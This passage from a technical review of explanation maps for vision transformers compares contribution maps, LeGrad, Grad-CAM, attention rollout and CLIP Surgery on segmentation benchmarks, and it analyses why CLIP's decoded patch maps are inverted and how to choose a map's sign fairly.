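Gandelsman and colleagues also subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes from their own maps, but they don't mention doing this for the other methods. Rollout and raw attention don't depend on the class, so the subtraction would leave zero everywhere in their maps. The gradient maps could have had a similar correction, by using the text vector minus the average text vector as the target. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the contributions and how much from the subtraction.

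Comparing these figures with scores for a different model would also be a mistake. Rollout and the method of Chefer and colleagues both had an mIoU about 15 points higher on an ImageNet classifier than on CLIP. Rollout's score on the classifier is slightly higher than the contribution map's on CLIP, but that is almost no evidence of how the two methods compare.

### How Grad-CAM can beat rollout and lose to it

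Grad-CAM is 3.9 points ahead of rollout on mIoU but 4.2 points behind on average precision. The rankings differ partly because the background makes up half of mIoU.

We can estimate the two halves from the published figures. Let $a$ be the accuracy and $x$ the share of all pixels that the map correctly marks as object. If the software pools the pixels of all the photographs, then

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{fg}} = \frac{x}{1-a+x}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{bg}} = \frac{a-x}{1-x}.$$

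The average of the two is the published mIoU, so we can solve for $x$. This gives two solutions, and the table below uses the one in which objects cover less than half of the total area.

| Map | Foreground IoU | Background IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution map | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Raw attention | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Attention rollout | 0.28 | 0.54 |

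On this estimate, Grad-CAM is the worst of the five at marking the object. It beats rollout on mIoU only because it marks less of the background.

Grad-CAM's lower average precision could come from ties. It sets negative totals to zero, so object and background patches can tie at that score. For example, suppose an image has 20 patches, five of them on the object, and Grad-CAM gives positive scores to two object patches and zero to the other 18. A cutoff at the mean marks only those two, which gives a foreground IoU of 0.40, a background IoU of 0.83 and an mIoU of 0.62. Average precision is only 0.55, because the other three object patches tie with all 15 background patches.

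Suppose rollout ranks one background patch first and the five object patches next, but its scores decline so gradually that the mean cutoff marks 12 patches. Foreground IoU is 0.42 and average precision is 0.71, both higher than Grad-CAM's. But the seven wrongly marked patches reduce background IoU to 0.53, so mIoU is only 0.48. Someone who can tune the cutoff should prefer rollout's map, though Grad-CAM's might be preferable for a ready-made outline.

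### Contribution maps for models without a text encoder

Classifiers such as DeiT have no text encoder, so their contributions cannot be compared directly with text. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) translates each contribution into CLIP's space. They applied this method to DeiT and to DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. They also tested Swin and MaxViT, which restrict attention to parts of the image and merge or pool patches as they go.

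The first step splits the image vector into parts. A program starts at the model's output and follows the computation backwards. It divides the result of each linear operation into a sum of terms and stops at the first non-linear operation on each branch. This avoids deriving a new formula for every architecture.

The second step trains one linear map $f_m$ for each component $m$ (an attention head, for instance). If $c_m$ is the component's contribution and $v$ is CLIP's image vector for the same photograph, training minimizes

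$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_m f_m(c_m),\; v\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_m \big\lVert f_m^{\top} f_m - I \big\rVert_F .$$

The first term aligns the sum of the translated contributions with the direction of CLIP's vector. The second keeps each $f_m$ close to a rotation or reflection, so a feature that dominates a component before translation still dominates it afterwards. Each component's contribution is a sum over tokens, so we can make a map by taking the inner product of each token's translated share with a text vector.

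The results on ImageNet-Segmentation were:

| Model | Map | Pixel accuracy (%) | Reported IoU (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Contribution map | 77.19 | 52.91 | 83.05 |
| DeiT | Chefer and colleagues | 73.07 | 47.85 | 78.70 |
| DeiT | Grad-CAM | 65.33 | 46.25 | 71.29 |
| DINO | Contribution map | 75.77 | 48.63 | 81.11 |
| DINO | Chefer and colleagues | 73.09 | 45.41 | 80.80 |
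| DINO | Grad-CAM | 70.45 | 43.09 | 74.81 |
| MaxViT | Contribution map | 71.63 | 42.37 | 72.37 |
| MaxViT | Grad-CAM | 47.32 | 17.05 | 42.43 |
| Swin | Contribution map | 71.36 | 43.38 | 76.20 |
| Swin | Grad-CAM | 59.73 | 23.60 | 53.65 |

The contribution map ranks first for all four models, but for DINO it leads Chefer and colleagues' map by only 0.3 points of average precision, which may not be a real difference. Chefer and colleagues' code doesn't support MaxViT or Swin, and there is no row for rollout.

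Either the study used a different definition of IoU from the usual one or some entries in the IoU column are wrong, so we shouldn't compare this column with the CLIP results. Under the usual definition, the average of foreground and background IoU is at least half the accuracy, because each IoU is at least as large as the share of all pixels that the map gets right for that class. For Grad-CAM on MaxViT, half the accuracy is 23.66%, but the reported IoU is 17.05%. The reported IoU in the Swin row is also less than half the accuracy.

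Grad-CAM's average precision on MaxViT, 42.43%, is also lower than LRP's on CLIP, which was close to random marking. This looks more like a failed adaptation to an unusual architecture than a finding about Grad-CAM in general. The contribution map also has difficulties with these models. It scores the tokens that enter each component, and in the later layers of Swin or MaxViT one token can represent a much larger area than an original patch. Balasubramanian and colleagues also leave MaxViT's convolutional blocks undivided.

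The translations may also have an advantage over the gradient maps because they were trained on ImageNet's validation photographs, which include all the photographs in ImageNet-Segmentation. The gradient maps had no such training. I expect any advantage to be small, because the training used no class labels or masks.

The translations are also rough. To check them on DeiT, Balasubramanian and colleagues listed the ten ImageNet classes that best described each component, once with DeiT's own output head and once after translation to CLIP. Only 18.5% of the descriptions matched exactly, compared with 8% for a single shared linear map. A highlighted patch in one of these patch maps could therefore partly reflect what the translation learned from CLIP.

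### How LeGrad works

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) makes a map from gradients with respect to attention weights, without multiplying those gradients by the weights. The final version appeared at ICCV 2025.

At each layer, LeGrad averages all the tokens and compares the average with the text vector $t$, which gives a score $s^l$. It then computes how much this score would rise if token $i$ gave slightly more attention to token $j$. After dropping the negative values, it averages over the heads, over every token $i$, and over the layers:

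$$E_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{K(N+1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^{l,k}}\right)^{+}.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}^{l,k}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $k$. LeGrad discards the class token's entry and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. For a classifier, a row of class weights replaces $t$.

To see what the gradient measures, we can leave out normalization and the small network that follows attention. More attention to token $j$ adds more of whatever the head copies from it, so

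$$\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^{l,k}} \approx \frac{1}{N+1}\; t\cdot W_{\text{proj}}\,W_{VO}^{l,k}\,h_j^{l-1}.$$

The right-hand side is a score for token $j$, decoded through the head's value-output matrix. A contribution map multiplies a similar score by the class token's attention weight, whereas LeGrad leaves that weight out. Leaving it out helps with attention sinks, from which the heads copy almost nothing, but it also means a patch can score highly even though the model barely attended to it.

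LeGrad also differentiates a score computed from the average of all the tokens, while CLIP computes its output from the class token alone. This doesn't matter for finding objects, but it weakens the claim that the map explains CLIP's output.

### LeGrad's scores against masks and points

On ImageNet-Segmentation, Bousselham and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.52%, an mIoU of 58.66% and an average precision of 82.49% for LeGrad, all three the highest in their table. They also report new figures for the contribution map of 73.01%, 40.26% and 81.40% on the same measures. Its mIoU is 14 points lower than in the 2023 comparison and slightly below rollout's, but its average precision is almost unchanged.

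The likely cause is the cutoff, which doesn't affect average precision. Bousselham and colleagues mark everything above 0.5 on the rescaled map. Solving for the two IoUs as before gives the contribution map a foreground IoU of about 0.08, compared with 0.38 in the 2023 figures, so the new cutoff apparently left most of the object unmarked. LeGrad leads by 18 points in mIoU but by only 1.1 points in average precision, which is the better guide to which map ranks the pixels correctly.

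The other six rows of their table match those of Gandelsman and colleagues to the second decimal place, so Bousselham and colleagues presumably copied them. If they did, the table mixes two sets of cutoffs. The two papers also describe the methods differently. The supplement to *LeGrad* describes a Grad-CAM that uses token features from layer 8, whereas the 2023 paper refers to Chefer and colleagues, who used attention weights from the last layer. The two papers even attribute the row for Chefer and colleagues to different methods by that team. Because of these mismatches, the label "ViT-B/16" is weak evidence about the backbone used in the 2023 paper.

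Bousselham and colleagues also tested three sizes of OpenCLIP on the validation photographs of OpenImages V7. The score is IoU computed over the labelled points, and they made maps only for classes present in each photograph. All figures are percentages:

| Map | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 |
| Contribution map | 9.44 | 21.73 | 23.74 |
| Attention rollout | 8.75 | 6.85 | 5.82 |
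| Grad-CAM | 8.72 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 5.87 | 2.51 | 9.49 |
| AttentionCAM | 5.87 | 4.74 | 1.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.85 |

AttentionCAM weights the last layer's attention maps by their average gradients. For Grad-CAM, the researchers searched over the layers and kept the best one, so a poor choice of layer did not put it at a disadvantage.

LeGrad scores between two and five times as high as the contribution map, but the fixed cutoff of 0.5 makes this gap hard to interpret. The cutoff especially penalizes raw attention, which tends to have a few very bright patches, often in the background, that can push the whole object below it. Bousselham and colleagues don't report average precision over the labelled points, which would have shown how much of the gap remains without a cutoff. Part of the gap may well be real, since OpenImages has thousands of classes,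 many of them rare.

A test with sound gives LeGrad better support. The ImageBind model places images and audio in the same space, so a recording can replace the text. On photographs from the ADE20K collection, LeGrad raised ImageBind's average precision at finding the source of a sound from 18.3% to 48.0%, and its mIoU from 18.1% to 38.9%. A gain that large in average precision can't come from the cutoff alone. With spoken descriptions instead of sounds, average precision rose only from 20.2% to 23.3%, which Bousselham and colleagues attribute to ImageBind's lack of training on speech.

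In the larger CLIP models, LeGrad needed more layers to reach its best score on OpenImages, and adding layers beyond that made little difference. On ViT-B/16, it processed 96 images per second, compared with 108 for Grad-CAM and 3.8 for the contribution map. The results for the largest model in the study, ViT-bigG/14 (about 2.5 billion parameters), come from deletion tests rather than masks.

### SigLIP, and whether the 2023 ranking held

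SigLIP is a later relative of CLIP. The version that Bousselham and colleagues tested, SigLIP-B/16, has no class token. Instead, an attention pooler, which is an extra attention step with one learned query, takes a weighted sum of the last layer's patch tokens. In their simplified formula, the image vector is

$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i W_V h_i^L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial (v\cdot t)}{\partial \alpha_i} = t\cdot W_V h_i^L .$$

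The gradient is exactly a decoded score for patch $i$, with the pooler's value matrix $W_V$ as the projection. LeGrad applies the pooler to every layer's tokens, drops the negative gradients and averages the results. Its SigLIP map is therefore the closest to a decoded map in these comparisons. It scored 25.40% on OpenImages, against 6.97% for Grad-CAM, 1.94% for Chefer and colleagues' map, 0.09% for raw attention and 0.07% for rollout.

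The SigLIP test included an unusual correction. All the methods highlighted the same background regions whatever the text, so Bousselham and colleagues made a second map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and set a patch to zero wherever that map exceeded 0.8. If they also applied this correction to rollout and raw attention, whose maps don't change with the prompt, it removed those methods' highest-scoring patches, which may partly explain why both scored close to zero.

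The contribution map has continued to outperform the older maps on DeiT, DINO, MaxViT and Swin, and at all three sizes of CLIP on OpenImages. The one exception is its mIoU in the LeGrad study's ImageNet test, and the cutoff appears to explain it. LeGrad has since outperformed the contribution map, though only narrowly on average precision. The SigLIP comparison omits the contribution map, so it does not test that map's place at the top of the 2023 ranking.

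The older maps have not ranked consistently. Raw attention beat rollout on ImageNet-Segmentation but came last at every model size on OpenImages. Chefer and colleagues' map ranked second in 2023, but on OpenImages it fell behind rollout in two of the three CLIP models. These results give little reason to treat any one of these maps as the standard baseline, so a benchmark of decoded maps should include several.

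### What the scores mean for a decoded map

None of these tables includes a centre-weighted map, so we don't know how much of any score a map could get without using the photograph.

A contribution map can also score poorly against a segmentation mask because it accurately shows what the model used. Gandelsman and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. ViT-L/14 classified only 47.7% of birds correctly in its worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the direct contributions of heads that seemed to specialize in location with their average values, accuracy in the worst group rose to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five trials. The background had evidently influenced many of CLIP's answers, so a faithful map of those images would include background and score lower against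 a mask of the bird.

The larger problem for decoded maps is that the contribution map uses the tokens that enter each attention layer, while a decoded map from the last layer uses only the tokens that leave that layer. The two maps therefore have no patch vector in common, and the contribution map could score 54.50% even if the decoded map marked the background.

LeGrad's results are slightly more encouraging because its gradients are close to decoded scores. But LeGrad passes the tokens through matrices that the model uses to copy information, and it combines many layers, so its results don't show that a single layer's patch tokens decode properly through the final projection.

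*Adversarial Normalization* (2023) comes closer to a readout for classifiers. Its method, ICE, learns to predict a class or "background" for every patch token. With the small DeiT-S model, it improved on earlier methods by 4.05% in accuracy and 3.94% in mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation. This suggests that patch tokens contain enough information to locate the object, at least after training with a suitable loss, but it doesn't show what the original output head would predict from them. For CLIP, CLIP Surgery and GEM (from *Grounding Everything* (2024)) aim to produce better maps from the patch tokens by changing the attention step before comparing the tokens with text.

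## Checking whether the map is inverted

CLIP's decoded maps usually mark the background. Schaffer and colleagues tested 41 models trained to match images with text, most of them versions of CLIP. In all 41, the background scored higher than the object in most photographs. Most of the ImageNet classifiers they tested showed the opposite pattern, but a few were inverted too. We therefore need to check a map's sign before interpreting a low score against a mask.

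### How often the object outscores the background

For each photograph, we average the decoded scores over the object's patches, $\mathcal{M}$, and over the remaining patches, $\mathcal{M}^c$:

$$S_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} s_i(c), \qquad S_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}^c|}\sum_{i \notin \mathcal{M}} s_i(c).$$

The measure $\mathcal{A}$ is the share of photographs in which $S_{\text{obj}}$ exceeds $S_{\text{bg}}$. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if $\mathcal{A}$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and "unexplainable" in between. A patch belongs to the object if more than half its pixels lie inside the mask.

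This measure needs no cutoff, and one stray bright patch seldom changes the result. In the 4 by 4 example map used earlier, the object patches average 0.525 and the background patches 0.167, so the map counts as aligned even though it fails the pointing game. However, $\mathcal{A}$ does not depend on the size of the difference, so a photograph where the object average is higher by 0.001 counts as much as one where it is higher by 5.

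An $\mathcal{A}$ near 50% is also ambiguous, because the maps may contain no information about the object, or half may be clearly aligned and half clearly inverted. The boundaries at one third and two thirds just divide the range into three equal parts. On a dataset as large as PartImageNet++, an $\mathcal{A}$ of 45% would indicate a real tendency towards inversion, although one too weak to be useful.

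These are some of the results on PartImageNet++:

| Model | $\mathcal{A}$ (%) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4 | 91.2 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5 | 92.6 |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1 | 93.2 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4 | 92.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 | 90.6 |
| SigLIP-B/32 with a class token | 22.5 | Not reported |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.3 | Not reported |
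| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0 | Not reported |

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two fell in between and four were inverted. An inverted classifier can still be accurate. DeiT-S/16 is inverted, yet it classified 90.6% of these photographs correctly. Related models can also behave differently. DeiT-B/16 is a larger model from the same family, and its maps are nearly always aligned. A ViT-B/16 had an $\mathcal{A}$ of 6.4% when trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss, and 98.7% when trained on the same ImageNet data without it.

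Averaging over all classes can hide differences between them, as it does for DINOv2-L/14. Schaffer and colleagues separated the animal classes from the others. In the last layer, the other classes were aligned and the animals fell in the middle range. One layer earlier, the animals were inverted and the other classes fell in the middle range. A benchmark that used only photographs of animals could therefore lead to a different conclusion about this model than one that used only vehicles and furniture.

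### Ruling out simpler explanations

The choice of layer does not explain the inversion. For models that use only the class token, Schaffer and colleagues decoded the second-to-last layer, because its patch tokens still pass information to the class token. Repeating the test on the last layer left every model in the same category, though some values changed considerably, such as CLIP-B/16's, which rose from 2.0% to 14.3%. In both ViT-B/16 and CLIP, early layers were uninformative and later ones became steadily more aligned or more inverted.

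DINOv2 needed different treatment because its classifier takes both the class token and the average of the last layer's patch tokens. The researchers put each patch token in the class token's place and left the average unchanged. They also trained new heads that used only the class token. This changed $\mathcal{A}$ by at most 5.1 percentage points and moved no model into a different category.

Long vectors might have caused the inversion in classifiers. If most logits are negative, doubling the length of an object patch's vector without changing its direction makes its logit more negative. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the four inverted classifiers with cosine similarity, which ignores length. The ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware training rose only from 6.4% to 8.4%, and DeiT-S/16 went from 1.4% to 1.3%.

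Registers, extra tokens where a model can store information about the whole image, don't explain the pattern either. Adding them raised $\mathcal{A}$ from 75.6% to 96.8% in the largest DINOv2 but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in DINOv2-L/14.

CLIP's training loss compares each image with every caption in the batch through a shared softmax, but the softmax isn't necessary for inversion. Schaffer and colleagues tested this by training a SigLIP model, whose loss scores each image-caption pair separately, on 400 million pairs. They gave it a class token, which the published versions lack. Its $\mathcal{A}$ was 22.5%, which is still inverted but higher than in any of the CLIP models. The softmax might therefore make inversion stronger, but this is only one training run.

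More data and longer training don't remove the inversion. In 29 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, $\mathcal{A}$ ranged from 2.0% to 13.8%. The researchers see an uneven trend towards stronger inversion with more data and training. For ViT-L/14 trained on 80 million pairs, $\mathcal{A}$ fell from 12.1% to 2.5% and then rose to 7.0% as training got longer.

### Training on synthetic images

Photographs differ in too many ways to show what causes inversion, so Schaffer and colleagues also trained small vision transformers on artificial images. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 by 8 object at a random position. For classifiers, the object's pixel values came from one of 10 or 20 random distributions, one per class. For CLIP-like models, the object and a paired vector standing in for the caption came from the same hidden variable. The background noise contained no information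 about the class or the caption.

The object-to-background noise ratio had the largest effect on the maps:

$$\text{OBNR} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average variance of the object's pixel values}}{\text{average variance of the background's pixel values}}}.$$

At a ratio of 1, the object is hard to separate from the background because their values vary by the same amount. Classifiers tended to be aligned at low ratios, inverted at high ratios and uninformative near 1. CLIP-like models tended to be inverted at both extremes and aligned near 1.

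These were only tendencies. The researchers trained each of 66 classifier set-ups and 81 CLIP-like set-ups with three random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the random samples. In one CLIP-like set-up, the three seeds produced an aligned model, an inverted model and an uninformative one, despite the same data distribution and architecture. If large models also vary this much, a retrained copy of a model needs its own sign check.

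The experiments show that the data can influence the sign, but they don't explain why CLIP is inverted. It's unclear what noise ratio would describe a photograph, where the background has structure and often gives evidence about the object.

### One classifier with three possible maps

A theorem in the same study shows that a model's answers don't determine the sign of its decoded map. It concerns an "image" that is just a list of $N$ numbers. One number, at a random position, is the object, and it comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ if the class is $i$. The other numbers are background, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The evidence for class $i$ at position $n$ is

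$$e_{i,n} = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\frac{z_n}{\sigma}\Big)^{2} - \Big(\frac{z_n-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^{2}\Big]\Big).$$

Up to a constant, the evidence $e_{i,n}$ is how many times more likely the value $z_n$ is if it came from an object of class $i$ than if it came from background. The object could be anywhere, so the best possible classifier sums the evidence over all positions, $v_i = \sum_n e_{i,n}$, and uses the logit $\log v_i + \beta_i$. The constant $\beta_i$ depends on how common the class is and how much its values vary.

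Schaffer and colleagues build this classifier as a transformer with one attention layer. Each patch token stores its evidence for every class, and the class token starts with zeros in those places. Every token attends equally to all $N+1$ tokens. The value matrix multiplies everything that attention copies by $(N+1)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a number we can choose. Attention therefore adds $\alpha v_i$ to every token. After the skip connection, the class token holds $\alpha v_i$ and patch token $n$ holds $e_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$. The output head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$:

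$$\text{class token: } \log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad \text{patch } n\text{: } \log\Big(v_i + \frac{e_{i,n}}{\alpha}\Big) + \beta_i .$$

The number $\alpha$ cancels for the class token but not for the patches. Suppose the evidence is 8 at the object and 1 at each of two background patches, so that $v_i = 10$. Before the logarithm and the constant, the values are:

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
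|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 11 |
| −1 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.08 | 10.01 |

With $\alpha = -1$, attention reverses the sign of the evidence and the head reverses it back. But a patch's own evidence reaches the head through the skip connection, so only the head reverses its sign, which inverts the map.

By the theorem, if the class and the background have different distributions, the object's expected score is higher than the background's for every positive $\alpha$ and lower for every $\alpha \le -1$. As $\alpha$ gets very large in either direction, the difference disappears in every image. The class logits are identical in all these cases, so no training loss based on them could be lower for the aligned version.

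The excluded values between −1 and 0 can require the logarithm of a negative number. Real output heads are linear. If we remove the logarithm to match them, the model still picks the best class and its maps follow the same pattern, but its probabilities are no longer exact.

Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very simple model, with one layer, one-dimensional data and one object. It also needs more dimensions than classes, whereas ViT-B/16 has 768 dimensions for 1,000 classes. The theorem proves that inversion is possible in an optimal classifier but doesn't show which real models will have it. The study leaves gradient methods to future work.

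### Why contribution maps can still find the object

The toy model shows why CLIP's contribution maps scored well against masks even though its decoded maps are inverted. Attention adds $\alpha e_{i,n}$ from patch $n$ to the class token, and the head divides this by $\alpha$. The patch's contribution, before the logarithm, is therefore $e_{i,n}$ for every value of $\alpha$. In the example, the contributions are 8, 1 and 1 whether the decoded map is aligned, inverted or nearly flat. Schaffer and colleagues didn't test contribution maps, but this result follows directly from their formulas.

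The same thing could happen in CLIP, because a contribution map passes each patch token through the value-output matrices and a decoded map does not. A cat patch can therefore score low for "cat" in the decoded map and still move the image vector towards "cat".

This also means an inverted decoded map is not evidence that CLIP recognises cats by their surroundings. CLIP does sometimes rely on the background, as the Waterbirds experiment showed, but we need an intervention or at least a contribution map to find out when it does.

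### Flipping or repairing CLIP's maps

*Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported the inversion four years earlier, in both vision transformer and convolutional versions of CLIP. It introduced mean score contrast (mSC), which rescales each map to 0–1 and subtracts the average background score from the average object score. A negative value means the map is inverted. Unlike $\mathcal{A}$, mSC reflects the size of the difference.

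Their simplest remedy, reversed CLIP (RCLIP), replaces every score $s$ in the rescaled map with $1-s$. On Pascal VOC 2012 with ViT-B/16, this raised the IoU with the object from 17.46% to 36.32%. The Grad-CAM map scored 18.12% and Chefer and colleagues' 2021 map scored 29.32%.

However, Li and colleagues chose the best cutoff separately for each test image, using its mask. This inflates the scores and makes the unflipped result look more informative than it is. If a map is badly inverted, the best cutoff may mark the whole picture, and the IoU then equals the object's share of the area. This probably explains why the unflipped maps from five quite different networks all scored between 17.3% and 18.0%.

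The same team went on to propose a more elaborate remedy, CLIP Surgery. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, argue that the inversion comes from attention between unrelated regions. To compute an attention weight, a transformer normally compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another, and then copies a value vector. CLIP Surgery compares the value vectors with each other instead:

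$$\text{softmax}(QK^\top)\,V \;\longrightarrow\; \text{softmax}(VV^\top)\,V,$$

leaving out a scaling factor. A cat patch now takes in information mostly from patches with similar content, which are more likely to show the cat.

Changing this step in several layers would disturb everything that follows, so CLIP Surgery adds a separate path. The original computation runs as usual, so CLIP's image vector doesn't change. The new path, which produces the map, collects the outputs of the modified attention steps from layer 7 onwards and leaves out the small networks.

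CLIP Surgery also subtracts a weighted average over all the class texts, similar to the subtraction Gandelsman and colleagues used. Li and colleagues found that an empty text highlighted much the same stray patches as real class names, so this step removes a pattern that has little to do with the chosen word.

The scores with ViT-B/16 on Pascal VOC 2012 were:

| Map | Foreground IoU (%) | mSC (%) |
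|---|---|---|
| Decoded map | 17.36 | −19.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.90 | −14.51 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 30.64 | 6.76 |
| Partial LRP | 31.73 | 8.88 |
| RCLIP | 37.36 | 18.51 |
| CLIP Surgery | 55.78 | 41.64 |

Grad-CAM's maps were inverted too, so the problem isn't limited to decoding. Some versions of Grad-CAM are close to a decoded map, which makes this less surprising. The table has no row for rollout, which the 2022 paper left out because it gives the same map for every class. We therefore can't tell from the table whether CLIP Surgery beats rollout.

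Most of the improvement comes from changing the attention. On the Pascal Context dataset, replacing attention in the last layer alone raised mSC from −16.73% to 29.13%. Changing several layers without the separate path gave −7.73%, and the full method reached 34.32%. Subtracting the average contributed only about 3 points, so the advantage over Grad-CAM would still be large without it.

GEM, the method from *Grounding Everything*, generalizes the attention change by also comparing queries with queries and keys with keys, and combining the results. Like CLIP Surgery, it needs no further training.

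### Is inversion a defect?

Li and colleagues treat inversion as a fault in CLIP. They attribute it to the lack of supervision for individual patches and point out that the maps contradict human perception. The repaired maps are more useful for finding objects. Schaffer and colleagues reply that nothing in the training requires patch tokens to decode correctly, so an inverted map doesn't show that anything went wrong.

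I think Schaffer and colleagues are right about the model. The toy theorem shows that an optimal classifier can still produce inverted maps, and inversion also occurs in DeiT-S/16, an accurate real classifier. The explanation of the cause has also changed, from the way CLIP pools its tokens into an image vector in the 2022 paper to attention between unrelated regions in the 2023 paper.

The evidence for the pooling explanation comes from Li and colleagues, who kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained only new image and text projections, using three ways of pooling the patch tokens. mSC was −13.86% with attention pooling, −4.11% with average pooling and 16.67% with max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each dimension. The patch tokens were the same each time, so the sign depended on the projection used to read them. This fits the view that the tokens contain information about the object's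 location but CLIP's own projection may not show it correctly.

The average-pooling result also suggests that flipping a map can sometimes hide the model's real behavior. With average pooling, each patch's unnormalized score is its share of the final score, as in a classifier that averages its patch tokens. If the background patches scored higher in that model, they probably contributed more to the match, although cosine similarities ignore differences in vector length. Flipping the map would then make it a less accurate description of the model, even though it would fit the mask better.

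CLIP Surgery has a similar problem because its map comes from a path that CLIP doesn't use to produce its answer, with different attention weights and no feed-forward networks. The map's high IoU is therefore not evidence that it shows why CLIP chose "cat".

### Choosing the sign fairly

If we flip maps, we should choose the sign on separate images with masks and then use that sign for every test image. A global flip would raise $\mathcal{A}$ from 2.0% to about 98% for CLIP-B/16 but lower it from 63.5% to 36.5% for DINOv2-L/14.

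We should never choose the sign separately for each test image. Suppose the maps are random noise, so the object scores higher than the background in half the test images. If we use the masks to flip the maps in the other half, $\mathcal{A}$ rises from 50% to 100%, although the maps still contain no information about the object.

A small set of images is enough to find the sign when the inversion is strong. With 100 images and a true $\mathcal{A}$ of 22.5%, as in SigLIP, there is almost no chance that most of the images would give the wrong sign. With an $\mathcal{A}$ of 41.1%, as in DINOv2-L/14 with registers, the chance is about 3%, but neither sign would give a good map for that model.

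The choice must be made separately for each model and layer. Given the split between animals and other classes in DINOv2-L/14, it could in principle be made for each class too. But that would add a setting for each of the 1,000 classes, and a rule based on a few images per class would often fit chance differences.

For a fair comparison, we should allow the other maps to be flipped too, since Grad-CAM was also inverted on CLIP. We have to flip Grad-CAM before setting its negative totals to zero, because zeroing them erases the differences between the patches that would rank highest after the flip.

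A flipped map can also fit the mask without depending on the word. It marks the patches that resemble "cat" least, and these might be the same patches that resemble "sofa" least. We can check this by testing, on photographs with two labelled objects, whether the flipped "cat" map fits the cat better than the sofa. We should also compare the flipped map with a centre-weighted map, since flipping a map that marks the edges of the picture gives one that marks the middle.

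Finally, we should report the unflipped score next to the flipped one. The unflipped score applies to anyone who uses the decoded map without flipping it and assumes that a warm patch for "cat" shows a cat.

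## Results for multimodal language models

Decoded maps work better in multimodal language models than in CLIP. In LLaVA, they locate the object about as well as CLIP's contribution maps do. In Qwen2-VL, they fit the object much better than attention rollout does, although the cutoff in that test probably disadvantaged rollout.

### LLaVA on ImageNet-Segmentation

Jiang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the object in each photograph, made a decoded map for that name, and scored it against the mask. They compared it with LLaVA's raw attention, the weights from the generated words to the visual tokens. They also made a contribution map and a raw attention map from LLaVA's image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14.

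| Map | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded map, LLaVA | 76.16 | 54.26 | 79.90 |
| Raw attention, LLaVA | 67.28 | 39.27 | 73.96 |
| Contribution map, CLIP | 75.57 | 53.60 | 80.22 |
| Raw attention, CLIP | 69.81 | 45.19 | 77.30 |

The decoded map and the contribution map perform almost equally well. The decoded map scores 0.7 points higher on mIoU and 0.3 points lower on average precision.

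LLaVA's result is much better than CLIP's own decoded maps would suggest. Schaffer and colleagues found that CLIP-L/14 scored the background above the object in about 96% of photographs, yet LLaVA builds its visual tokens from the patch tokens of such an encoder. The patch tokens probably contained the necessary information all along, but CLIP's projection was trained only on the class token, whereas LLaVA's adapter and language model were trained on the patch tokens.

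The decoded map's lead over LLaVA's raw attention is larger, at 15 points of mIoU and 5.9 points of average precision. (Jiang and colleagues report the second gap as a relative improvement of 8.03%.) Solving for foreground IoU as we did for the CLIP results gives about 0.36 for the decoded map and 0.13 for LLaVA's raw attention. The threshold therefore seems to have left most of the object unmarked in the attention maps, even though they ranked the pixels only somewhat worse. Jiang and colleagues mention using a threshold for the test but don't give its value.

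The table has no row for rollout or Grad-CAM, so it doesn't show how the decoded map compares with either.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the highest score in a map can separate real objects from hallucinated ones in the models' captions. On 5,000 COCO photographs, this score improved average precision by 22.45% in LLaVA and 47.17% in InstructBLIP over the model's output probability for the word. InstructBLIP gained more even though its visual tokens do not keep their correspondence with patches, which suggests that a readout can detect an object without locating it.

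Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues bears on whether LLaVA uses what the visual tokens contain. They took a vector for an object's name from the language model and subtracted its direction from every visual token at one layer. LLaVA then stopped mentioning 86.0% of the hallucinated objects but only 6.9% of the real ones. They conclude that hallucinated objects are represented more weakly in the visual tokens. Because they edited the whole image, the experiment can't show whether the patches that a decoded map ranks highest matter more than the others.

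### Comparing logit maps with rollout and Grad-CAM

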